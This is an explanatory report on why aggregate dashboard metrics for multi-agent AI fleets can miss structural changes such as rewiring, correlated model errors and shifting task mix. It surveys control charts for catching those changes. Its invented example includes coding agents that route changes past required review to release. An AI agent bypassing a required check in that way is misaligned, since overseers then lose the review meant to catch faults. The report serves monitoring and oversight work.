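# Why aggregate health metrics for multi-agent AI systems can miss structural change

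## Agent fleets, their dashboards and the meaning of structural change

Aggregate health metrics are summary figures, such as success rate, response time and cost, that organisations use to monitor many AI agents at once. These figures can all stay within their usual limits while the agents change how they work together, including which agents pass work to which, which ones check the others, and how often several fail on the same task. Epidemiologists and factory engineers knew versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence about it comes from their fields.

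An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over several steps, with some memory of what it has done. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when the software around it lets it search a database, run a program, look at the result and choose what to do next. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish agents from fixed pipelines, which chain several model calls in an order a programmer set beforehand. This difference matters for monitoring because anyone can read a pipeline's structure from its code, whereas an agent picks its next step, and often its next partner, while it runs.

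A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs and monitors together. Fleets often grow piecemeal. In an example from Reid and colleagues, departments automate their work separately, and then the personnel agent that processes a new employee needs the IT agent to open accounts and the finance agent to set up pay. Some fleets have a central agent that hands out every task. In others, the agents talk freely or look for each other when their work overlaps, so nobody has a complete plan of who works with whom, and the operator can only find out by observing. Honeycomb (2026) reported that 71 percent of respondents to its survey were deploying agents faster than they could manage or govern them. Honeycomb sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in that number, but the complaint is plausible.

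This report uses the example of an invented software company that runs 200 agents in eight groups of 25. Intake agents sort customers' requests, research agents gather background, and planning agents break each request into tasks. Coding agents write the changes to the software and testing agents run them. Review agents read each change and approve it or send it back. Release agents put approved changes into service, and support agents answer customers' later questions. The fleet handles about 1,000 requests a day. Any agent can send a message to any other. Coding agents are instructed to send their changes to review, but no software lock enforces this.

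This fleet's interaction network records which agents pass messages, tasks or files to which others, and how often. Among 200 agents, 39,800 one-way connections are possible, too many for anyone to look at. Measuring interaction by group instead gives 64 rates, one for each combination of a sending and a receiving group, including groups that send to themselves. These are called block rates.

### From traces to a green dashboard

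A fleet dashboard gets its data from traces, each of which records the steps in one task. Most vendors build on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for these records. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each step is a "span", an entry with a name, start and end times, a status, and the identifier of the parent step that triggered it. A customer's request for a new login page would produce a tree of spans, with the intake agent's work at the top, a call to a research agent below it, and the research agent's database searches below that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists what software should record when one agent starts another, including the agent's name and version, the underlying model, the amount of text it processed and the type of any error.

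Vendors turn these records into much the same dashboards, which typically show five kinds of figure. Grafana Labs' *Use built-in dashboards* groups its figures into activity, performance, tokens and cost, tools, and quality. The overview page in Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* shows health scores, counts of active agents, error rates and compliance metrics. Sentry shows agent runs, average and 95th-percentile durations, tokens and tool calls.

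| Figure | Meaning | How software computes it from traces |
|---|---|---|
| Success and error rate | Share of steps that ended without, or with, a technical error | Counts spans by status |
| Latency percentiles | The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 percent of steps finish | Subtracts start time from end time and sorts the results |
| Tokens | Amount of text, in words or parts of words, that the models read and wrote | Adds up the counts on the spans |
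| Cost | Money spent on the models | Multiplies tokens by each model's price |
| Judged output quality | Score that a person, a program or another AI model gave the output | Averages the scores attached to spans |

Each of these is an aggregate metric: one figure that sums or averages over many agents, tasks or time periods.

A reported success may not mean that an agent did its task correctly. Dynatrace, also a monitoring vendor, takes its success rate from the status field of the spans, and the default status in OpenTelemetry means only that the step finished without an error. A review agent that approves a faulty change has finished without an error, so its work counts as a success even if the customer's login page doesn't work. AWS's *AGENTPERF01-BP02 Implement comprehensive performance telemetry*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that operators may have to add their own metrics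 for task success and cost per task. Technical failures can also go unnoticed. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* mentions tool calls that silently drop their result, and errors in one step that never reach the step above it.

The judged quality score, the only one of the five figures that concerns the content of the work, fills part of this gap. Some operators already watch it next to the technical figures. Microsoft, for example, describes sending evaluation scores to the same dashboards that show server health. But the score is still an average over outputs, and it can be no more reliable than the judge.

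More information is lost when traces are turned into metrics. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* recommends storing the duration of model calls as a histogram, which counts the calls that fall into each duration range. Its 14 boundaries double from a hundredth of a second to about 82 seconds. The standard labels on these counts include the model, its provider and the kind of operation, but not the agent. A newer metric measures whole agent invocations, and the labels Dynatrace lists for it are the invoked agent's name, its model and the class of any error, but not the caller. From this metric, the example company could learn how often its review agents ran and how long they took, but not whether the work came from the coding agents or from somewhere else.

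The traces do keep that information, if the engineers set them up well. Honeycomb advises that the calling agent, rather than the called one, should write the span for the call. The span's position in the tree then identifies the caller and its label identifies the agent called, so a program can map the whole interaction network from a week of traces. Several things can make that map wrong. If a helper agent inherits the name of the agent that started it, the two look like one. AWS points out that every handoff has to pass on the trace identifier, or a single request breaks into disconnected fragments. Two agents that communicate by editing the same file may leave no call between them. The conventions for naming fields are also still changing, and an upgrade that renames a field could make a busy agent seem to disappear. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June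 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

Current dashboards show more than fleet totals. Grafana Labs offers cost, number of invocations and 95th-percentile duration for each agent, and Microsoft lets an operator move from the fleet figures to the traces of a single agent. A metric reported separately for each group, route or task type is a stratified metric, and these breakdowns apply the idea to individual agents. They help when an agent is slow or expensive, but they describe agents one at a time, and an operator usually opens individual traces only after some other figure has given a reason to look.

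That reason normally comes from an alert. Grafana Labs suggests alerting when the error rate exceeds a threshold, 95th-percentile latency exceeds its target, daily cost exceeds the budget, or the evaluation score falls below a quality threshold. A dashboard is green when every metric is within its alert limits. Suppose the example company sets its limits at a 5 percent error rate, 40 minutes for 95th-percentile latency, $6,000 a day, and an average quality score of 0.80 out of 1. On an ordinary day its figures are 3 percent, 31 minutes, $5,100 and 0.86, so the dashboard is green. A dashboard can also be green because data is missing. Dynatrace notes that when the token metric does not arrive, its cost tiles show $0 and no visible error.

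### Six types of structural change

A structural change is a lasting change in the interaction network, in the agents' roles, or in how strongly their behaviour is correlated. The word "lasting" is there to exclude the busy Monday and the one odd request. Six types cover most of what an operator might care about, and in the example fleet they would look like this:

- Rewiring of who talks to whom: the coding agents stop putting their questions to the research agents and put about the same number to the support agents.
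- Concentration on one agent: a single review agent comes to handle 60 percent of all changes, and the other 24 share the rest.
- Merging or splitting of groups: the coding and testing agents exchange so many messages that they work as one group of 50, or the research agents fall into two halves that no longer exchange any.
- A bypassed checking step: the coding agents send a third of their changes straight to the release agents, past review.
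- Growing correlation between agents: each review agent misses as many faults as before, but now they all miss the same ones.
- A shift in which group does which tasks: the planning agents begin to write small changes themselves, and the coding agents spend more of their day on tests.

The types overlap. A bypassed check is a kind of rewiring, but it has its own entry because a missing check has consequences that a change in how agents ask questions may not. Growing correlation, unlike the other types, can leave the interaction network unchanged, so it appears only when someone compares the mistakes of different agents. When agents make the same mistakes, a second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this correlation can arise. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents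 reinforce each other's errors where they should have judged independently. A shift of tasks can also be hard to detect from message counts, which don't show what the messages were about.

Structural change doesn't require a malfunction or an agent with bad intentions. Reid and colleagues note that a new model version can alter the behaviour of a whole multi-agent system, and that agents that keep adapting to each other can suddenly abandon a stable pattern. Operators also restructure their fleets on purpose, and a monitor will detect these planned changes along with the unplanned ones.

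### Good outputs, changed structure and changes that matter

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the outputs are good now, whether the structure has changed, and whether the change matters. Answering one does not answer the others.

In the case of the bypassed review, suppose 4 percent of the coding agents' changes contain a serious fault and review catches three quarters of those. If every change is reviewed, 1 percent of the changes that go into service are faulty. If a third of them skip review, that doubles to 2 percent. The technical error rate should stay the same, and both cost and waiting time probably improve because the fleet is doing less work. Even if the quality judge scored all the extra faulty changes at zero, the average would fall by only about 0.01, from 0.86 to 0.85. The dashboard stays green, which is still the correct answer to the first question, since 98 percent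 of the changes are free of serious faults.

If the coding agents were much better and only one change in a thousand had a serious fault, the same bypass would again double the number of faulty changes that get through, from one in 4,000 changes to one in 2,000. The structural change is identical, but the company might reasonably decide to accept it or even make it official. Some structural changes are clear improvements, as when research agents split into two specialist groups and answer faster. Quality can also fall across the fleet without any structural change, as when the supplier of the underlying model ships a poor update but messages still follow the same routes.

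The three questions also require different evidence. The dashboard addresses the first, to the extent that its quality scores are sound. For the second, an operator needs a record of interactions over time and some idea of how much they normally vary. The third depends on what the structure was for, which someone who knows the work has to explain. This third question is the reason for watching structure. As Reid and colleagues write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An operator who treats good outputs as proof of an intact structure may not learn that the review is missing until a serious fault gets through.

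### Normal variation and the control chart

Whether a structure has changed is partly a statistical question, because every fleet's behavior varies from day to day. Factory engineers handle this with a control chart, which plots a statistic over time with limits that mark its normal variation. The example company might plot the daily share of code changes that pass through review. It first estimates the limits from a stretch of past data, called the baseline period. Over 60 days the share stays between 97 and 99 percent (a few trivial corrections always skip review), so the company sets the limits just outside that range. When the share later drops to 91 percent one day, it falls below the lower limit and the chart signals a possible change.

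Control limits are based on how a metric normally varies, whereas the company based its dashboard's 5 percent alert limit on the error rate it could tolerate. If the rate normally moves between 2.5 and 3.5 percent and then jumps to 4.5, the dashboard gives no alert, but a control chart of the same rate would signal at once. However, a control chart of the overall error rate still tracks an aggregate metric, which the review bypass may not change.

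If coding agents were already skipping review during the 60-day baseline period, skipping will look normal on the chart. The company can use a fixed baseline, estimating the limits once, or a moving baseline, re-estimating them continually from recent data. A moving baseline prevents alarms about old, accepted changes. But it can also adjust to a slow decline, so that the share of code changes that are reviewed falls by one percentage point a month without ever crossing the limits.

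Engineers judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of observations until it signals. The run length should be long when nothing has changed, because every signal is then a false alarm, and short after a change. The moment the fleet's behavior really changes is the change point, and the signal nearly always comes some time after it. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but a longer wait for the signal, and narrower limits do the opposite. This trade-off gets worse with more charts. One daily chart that gives a false alarm once a year is easy to live with, but if the company kept such a chart for each of its 64 block rates, it would have a false alarm about every six days, and its engineers would soon stop looking at the charts.

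## Why averages and totals cannot register some changes

Many different states of a fleet can give an aggregate metric the same value. Suppose f is the metric and a change takes the fleet from state x to state y, where f(x) = f(y). The metric doesn't move, and any rule that uses only f gives the same result for x and y. An alert on the metric therefore can't detect the change, even with tighter limits or with the metric plotted every minute instead of every day.

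The example company has 64 block rates. If the dashboard reports only the total number of messages, 63 of the rates can vary freely, within limits, as long as the last one makes up the difference. Reporting how many messages each of the eight groups sends and receives adds 16 figures, but 49 of the rates can still vary freely. For instance, the coding agents might send 100 changes a day to the release agents instead of the review agents, so those changes skip review. If the testing agents also send 100 fewer messages a day to release and 100 more to review, every group still sends and receives as many messages as before.

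A sum over agents, such as the fleet's total cost, adds up terms that each depend on only one agent's record. It therefore cannot show which agents work together or whether two agents fail on the same task. Similarly, an average vaccination rate does not show whether unvaccinated people live close together.

### Two triangles and a ring

Suppose a system has six agents, A to F. At first A, B and C all exchange messages with one another, and so do D, E and F, so the links form two separate triangles. Then A and C stop exchanging messages, as do D and F, and new links form between C and D and between F and A. The six agents are now linked in a single ring, in the order A, B, C, D, E, F and back to A. If every link carries 50 messages a day, each agent handles 100 messages a day both before and after the change.

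Now suppose one agent gets a price wrong, and every agent that receives the wrong price passes it on to its own partners.

| | Two triangles | One ring |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 6 | 6 |
| Partners per agent | 2 | 2 |
| Messages per agent per day | 100 | 100 |
| Agents with the wrong price after one round of messages | 3 | 3 |
| After two rounds | 3 | 5 |
| After three rounds | 3 | 6 |

The mistake reaches everyone in the ring but stays within one group of three in the triangles, although the first round of messages looks the same in both cases.

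Network researchers use this kind of rewiring as an experimental tool. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025) describes picking two links at random, exchanging their endpoints, and rejecting the swap if it would break the network apart. Every member keeps the same number of links, so any difference in how something spreads must come from the rewiring. Because those numbers stay the same, a dashboard that counts links or messages would miss the swap.

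Breaking the metrics down by agent doesn't help, because all six agents have the same figures before and after. Adding figures about each agent's partners doesn't help either. An analyst could label each agent with its number of partners, then add the partners' labels, then those of the partners' partners, and so on. This procedure, called the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, separates most pairs of networks. Here, though, the agents' labels always match, because every agent has two partners, each of whom also has two partners. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) uses two triangles and a six-member ring as an example of a pair that the test cannot separate. According to *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022), the test fails for any two networks of the same size in which all members have the same number of links. Neural networks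 that work by passing information between neighbours have the same limitation, and without distinguishing labels they cannot count the separate pieces of a network.

A list of each agent's partners by name, taken from the traces, would show the change. A's partners were B and C and are now B and F. Counting triangles would also work in this case, since there were two and now there are none.

A few statistics about the whole network may still miss differences in its structure. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Chen, Soni et al., 2018) presents four networks that each have 12 members, 21 links, 10 triangles, the same shortest loop length and the same value on a standard measure of clustering. Yet one is in separate pieces, and another would split if a single member left. Larger networks leave more room for such cases, since there are 274,668 different networks with nine members and about 6 ×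 10²² with 16. Extra statistics narrow the possibilities, but many of them tend to move together, so an operator has to choose ones that depend on the feature of interest, such as the number of separate groups when the concern is isolation.

### A hundred agents that fail together

Agents can also start to fail together while every link stays the same. Suppose 100 agents each do one task per round and each fail 2 percent of the time. The fleet failure rate, the share of agents that fail in a given round, averages 2 percent regardless of how the failures are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

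The relation between failures affects how widely the rate swings from round to round. Write p for each agent's failure probability, n for the number of agents, and r for the correlation between two agents' failures. This correlation is 0 when one agent's failure gives no information about another's, and 1 when they always fail together. One agent's outcome has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of p(1 − p). The variance of the sum contains n of these terms, one per agent, plus n(n − 1) terms of size r × p(1 − p), which come from the pairs. Dividing by n² turns the sum into a rate:

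Variance of the fleet failure rate = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation, the square root of this, measures a typical swing in percentage points.

| Correlation r | Average failure rate | Standard deviation | Independent agents that would swing as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.4 points | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 2.0 points | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 4.6 points | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 9.9 points | 2 |
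| 1 | 2% | 14.0 points | 1 |

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of independent agents, shown in the last column. At r = 0.5, a fleet of 100 is about as steady as two independent agents.

At r = 1, the dashboard shows no failures in 98 percent of rounds, and all 100 agents fail in the other 2 percent. Most of the time, this fleet looks healthier than one with independent failures, where at least one agent fails in 87 percent of rounds.

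A dashboard that averages over time hides most of the difference. If the fleet completes 1,000 independent rounds a day, the standard deviation of the daily failure rate is 0.04 points at r = 0 and 0.31 points at r = 0.5. Even at r = 0.5, an alert limit of 5 percent is nearly ten standard deviations above the 2 percent mean. The daily figure stays close to that mean, although a large part of the fleet may have failed at once in some rounds.

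Correlation matters most where agents are supposed to back each other up. In the example company, review misses a quarter of the serious faults. If two review agents read every change and each misses a quarter, the chance that both miss a given fault is p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is each agent's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. That chance is 6 percent if their misses are independent, 16 percent at r = 0.5, and 25 percent at r = 1, when the second reviewer adds nothing. Each reviewer's own miss rate is 25 percent in all three cases.

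Adding r to the dashboard would still miss some changes, because r is itself an average over pairs. For example, if three agents each fail half the time, independently of one another, all three fail together in one round out of eight. Suppose the first two stay independent, but the third now fails exactly when their outcomes match. It still fails half the time, and the correlation between any two agents is still zero, yet all three fail together in one round out of four. The variance of the fleet failure rate doesn't change either, since it depends only on the agents' individual failure rates and pairwise correlations.

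Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general version and found signs of the same gap in real models. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. Because the observed figure rests on only 17 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain.

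### How correlated language models' errors are

The value of r has to be measured, and most measurements for language models are far above zero. The measurement closest to an agent fleet comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which reports 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another and a program scored both. When the two agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks in which either failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. Some of this might come from the handoff, since the second agent starts from what the first one gives it. But giving the second agent a different model reduced the correlation, so the shared model was at least part of the cause. It made no further difference whether the different model came from another vendor.

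Correlations are also high when copies of a model answer separately. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model answering forecasting questions, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 by model family. By the design-effect formula, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2 percent of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the results show no sign of a benefit from having ten agents.

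Mixing models from different companies usually lowers the correlation between their errors without removing it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above one divided by that average, or about 2.6. Chen's pool of 15 models had average correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, and models from the same family were only slightly more alike than the rest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, for three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It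 gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answer, which a majority vote then selects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

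Some pairs of models are only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 within one cluster of models but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two that did best on its 62 tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.74 between versions of the same two model families on its forecasting questions, so a low correlation on one kind of task is weak evidence of a low correlation on another. Redundancy can still help when errors are correlated. In the Knight–Leveson software experiment, people independently wrote programs from the same specification, and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found that combining several versions by vote still improved reliability on average.

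Researchers also disagree about what these correlations measure. Models may make errors on the same questions simply because those questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that much of the apparent correlation disappears once the analysis allows for each question's difficulty, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the researchers include. Kohli instead shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree, and found that shared difficulty of that kind would produce a correlation of only 0.06, far below the measured 0.39. Both results can be right, because *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. A question that misleads models but not people therefore counts as difficult, and the errors models share on it no longer add to the measured correlation.

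Joint failures matter to an operator whichever description is better, but the explanation affects how to interpret a change in r. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities. Copies of one model made practically unrelated errors once the analysis subtracted their average error on each question. But those average errors correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.83 between different models, so the correlation depended on the questions as well as the models. In a fleet, r could rise without any change in the agents because customers started sending more requests of a kind that misleads every model.

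In the fleet of 100, correlations between 0.4 and 0.7 would give a standard deviation of 9 to 12 points. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli's models were wrong on about 30 percent of questions, and agents that fail 2 percent of the time may not have the same correlation. Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that ranking two setups by this kind of correlation can put them in the wrong order when their agents fail at different rates.

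### Steady totals with a changing mix

A total can also stay the same when two changes cancel out. Suppose the example company sorts its 1,000 daily requests into hard and easy ones and checks which its agents completed correctly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests | 400 of 500 correct (80%) | 210 of 300 correct (70%) |
| Easy requests | 475 of 500 correct (95%) | 665 of 700 correct (95%) |
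| All requests | 875 of 1,000 correct (87.5%) | 875 of 1,000 correct (87.5%) |

The agents have become worse at hard requests, but the overall success rate doesn't change because fewer hard requests arrive. The number of failed hard requests even falls, from 100 to 90, so a chart of that count would suggest an improvement. Larger declines can go unnoticed in the same way. If only a tenth of requests were hard, success on them could drop to 20 percent and the overall rate would still be 87.5 percent.

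With slightly different numbers, the total moves in the wrong direction. If the hard share falls to 20 percent, success on hard requests to 70 percent and success on easy ones to 94 percent, the total rises to 89.2 percent even though the agents are now worse at both kinds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote a paper on it in 1951. Karl Pearson and colleagues had described a similar effect in 1899, and Udny Yule in 1903 (Pearl, 2013, *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*).

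The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's own example of 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. But among men, 62 percent of the treated recovered compared with 57 percent of the untreated, and among women, 44 percent compared with 40 percent. Women recovered less often than men and made up most of the treated group, which pulled its average down. Similarly, early in the Covid pandemic, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group.

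According to Pearl, an action that raises the chance of success in every subgroup must also raise the overall chance, provided it doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The reversal in the example fleet therefore comes from the changing mix. For medical trials, Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, already recommended either reporting the groups separately or giving each treatment to the same proportion of each group. Similarly, the company can report a stratified metric or calculate the total as if half of all requests were still hard. The second method gives 82.5 percent after the change, five points lower than before.

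However, the combined figure is sometimes the right one. Simpson's paper included another example, about a pack of cards, where Simpson thought the combined table gave the sensible answer. The same could be true of the fleet. Suppose no agent has become any better or worse, but the intake agents have begun to label 200 of the simpler "hard" requests as easy. If 190 of those 200 succeed, the result is the table above, with 210 of 300 hard requests correct and 665 of 700 easy ones. In that case, the unchanged total is right and the ten-point drop in hard-task success is an artefact of the labels. Both explanations fit the figures, so someone has to check whether the requests changed or only their labels did, for example by having people relabel a sample by one fixed standard.

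A related mistake, the ecological fallacy, is to draw conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. The classic paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* by the sociologist W. S. Robinson (1950), used the 1930 United States census. Nearly 10 percent of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of native-born people, so among individuals there was a weak positive correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across the country's nine regions, however, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.619. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled mostly in regions where few of the native-born were illiterate.

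Robinson explains this with the same invariance argument. The regional percentages use only the row and column totals of each region's table, and many different sets of inner cells have the same totals. An operator faces this problem when one dashboard panel shows that 10 percent of code changes skipped review and another shows that 2 percent were faulty. Out of 1,000 changes, anywhere from 0 to 20 could be both unreviewed and faulty. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the same bounds to chains of agents. If four agents each succeed 75 percent of the time, the chance that all four succeed on the same task could be anywhere from 0 to 75 percent. Multiplying the four rates gives 32 percent, but that is correct only if the successes are independent.

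### How hidden changes leak into other figures

A metric is certain to miss a change only when the change leaves it exactly the same, and few real changes do. If all 64 block rates shifted at random, their total would almost always move a little, and offsetting changes in task mix rarely cancel exactly either. According to simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, a full Simpson reversal occurs in at most about 3 percent of randomly generated tables. In practice, the movement has to be large enough to stand out from normal variation, so even a partial offset can keep a serious decline within the limits.

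But changes in a working fleet aren't random, and some plausible ones make offsetting effects more likely. If routing software sends fewer hard requests to agents that have been failing on them, it produces the offset in the table above. Budget caps hold total cost steady while the work behind it changes. How often this happens in real fleets is an open question, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on the 3 percent figure.

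A change that cancels out in one metric often appears in another. If a hard request costs $7.60 and an easy one $2.60, the shift towards easy requests lowers the company's daily cost from $5,100 to $4,100. A control chart with upper and lower limits would probably flag this drop of about a fifth, but the company's alert triggers only when cost exceeds $6,000, so the dashboard stays green. An engineer who notices the drop still will not know the reason, since a price cut by the model's supplier would look the same.

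Positive correlation between models increases the variance of their combined count. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used this to estimate how alike five models were. The number of models that voted yes on a package had a variance of 1.17, where independent votes would have given 0.38. By the design-effect formula, that implies a correlation of about r = 0.52, which makes the five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. This correlation is between answers, so it includes cases where the models agreed because they were right. An operator could apply the same calculation to failures, using only the fleet failure rate for each round. A control chart could detect a rise in correlation even from daily averages. If its three-standard-deviation limits were set while failures were independent, a rise to r = 0.5 would put the daily rate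 outside them on about two days in three.

Small correlations are much harder to notice, and they can still be dangerous. Suppose that in one round out of a hundred, all 100 agents depend on the same thing, such as a shared document, and succeed or fail together, while in the other rounds they fail independently. The correlation is then r = 0.01, which raises the standard deviation only from 1.4 to 2.0 points. But all 100 agents now fail at once about every 5,000 rounds, which would practically never happen if they were independent. There is a similar excess at the extremes in Kohli's data, where all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli could see this because a test with known answers contains many chances for joint failure. A fleet that completes one round an hour would run for about seven months, on average,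 before its first total failure.

The six agents in the ring pose a similar problem. A mistake that spreads there reaches six agents instead of three, and a metric that counts wrong answers would eventually show the difference. Until a mistake spreads, the two networks give identical figures. If passing on a wrong price isn't counted as an error, the error rate will stay the same even after the mistake spreads.

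## Control charts and change-point detection for several signals at once

Most changes in a fleet leave some trace in the recorded metrics, but the trace may be small, brief, or visible only in how two metrics move relative to each other. Over the past century, industrial engineers have developed control charts to distinguish such traces from normal variation. The charts differ mainly in how much past data they use and whether they follow one metric or several.

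### Three charts for a single metric

Walter Shewhart proposed the basic control chart in the 1920s. The NIST handbook *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* describes the method. An engineer estimates a metric's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the baseline period and draws limits at μ ± 3σ. Suppose the example company's share of reviewed code changes had a mean of 98 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points over the 60-day baseline. The limits would then be 96.8 and 99.2 percent.

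If the values follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, a daily value falls outside 3σ limits with probability 0.0027. The average run length, which is the average number of days until the chart signals, is the reciprocal of that probability, or about 370 days. If four more changes in every thousand skip review, the mean falls by one standard deviation, to 97.6 percent. The lower limit is then two standard deviations below the mean, so a daily value falls below it with probability 0.023, and the chart takes 44 days on average to signal. If the mean falls by three standard deviations, the chart takes two days on average.

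The figure of 370 assumes that the engineer knows σ exactly. With 60 daily values, an error of 10 percent in σ is common. If the estimate is 10 percent too low, false alarms come every 144 days on average, and if it is 10 percent too high, every 1,034 days. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to take at least 25 samples of four measurements each before calling a process stable. But Woodall, Zhao and colleagues (2016) write in *An overview and perspective on social network monitoring* that even for one normally distributed metric, it isn't possible to collect enough baseline data to guarantee a chosen run length.

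A Shewhart chart is slow to signal small shifts because each decision uses only the latest value. Seven days in a row at 97.4 percent would look odd, but the chart would not signal because each value is within the limits. Engineers sometimes add rules to catch these patterns, such as signaling after eight consecutive values on the same side of the mean. According to NIST, the usual set of extra rules raises the false alarm rate from one in 371 observations to one in 92. Two other charts instead include past values in the plotted statistic.

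The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average z, which each new value x pulls towards itself:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With the weight λ at 0.2, today's value counts for 20 percent of the average, yesterday's for 16, the previous day's for 13, and so on. An average varies less than single values do, so the limits can be tighter. After the first few observations they settle at

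μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

where L is a number close to 3. At λ = 0.2, the square root is one third. At λ = 1 the chart is simply a Shewhart chart, as Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* points out.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations. Write y for the metric's distance from its baseline mean, in standard deviations. One sum collects upward deviations and the other downward ones:

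C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − yₜ − k)

Each step subtracts an allowance k, so the sums keep returning to zero under ordinary noise. A lasting shift larger than k makes one sum climb until it passes a limit h, usually 4 or 5. Engineers normally set k to half the shift they want to detect.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, applies all three charts to the same simulated data. Seven values come from a process with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the next eight from one with a mean of about 56.5. No value leaves the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. The EWMA passes its limit at the tenth value, the third after the shift, and the CUSUM passes its limit at the twelfth. One short series can't rank the charts, so the chapter also gives their average run lengths, in observations:

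| Lasting shift in the mean | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The Shewhart and EWMA charts are the easiest to compare because they give false alarms equally often. The EWMA detects small shifts much faster and 3σ shifts at least as quickly. The Shewhart chart is faster than a CUSUM only for large shifts (1.2 observations versus 2.0 at 4σ), and engineers often run those two together.

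All these figures assume that the shift lasts. If it ends within a day, a chart's memory of earlier data makes the shift harder to detect. A one-day jump of 4σ has an 84 percent chance of crossing a Shewhart limit, but it moves an EWMA with λ = 0.2 by only 0.8σ, against a limit of about 1σ, so the EWMA has roughly a 30 percent chance of signaling that day. Every chart in the table will probably miss a shift of 0.5σ that ends after ten days. For temporary changes, Woodall and colleagues prefer to judge a chart by the probability that it signals while the change is in effect.

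An engineer can also make a CUSUM temporarily more sensitive by starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. This is useful after a repair or a model update, when a problem is more likely than usual. It reduces the average delay for a 1σ shift from 10.4 to 6.4 observations, and the average run length without a change only from 465 to 430.

### Hotelling's T-squared

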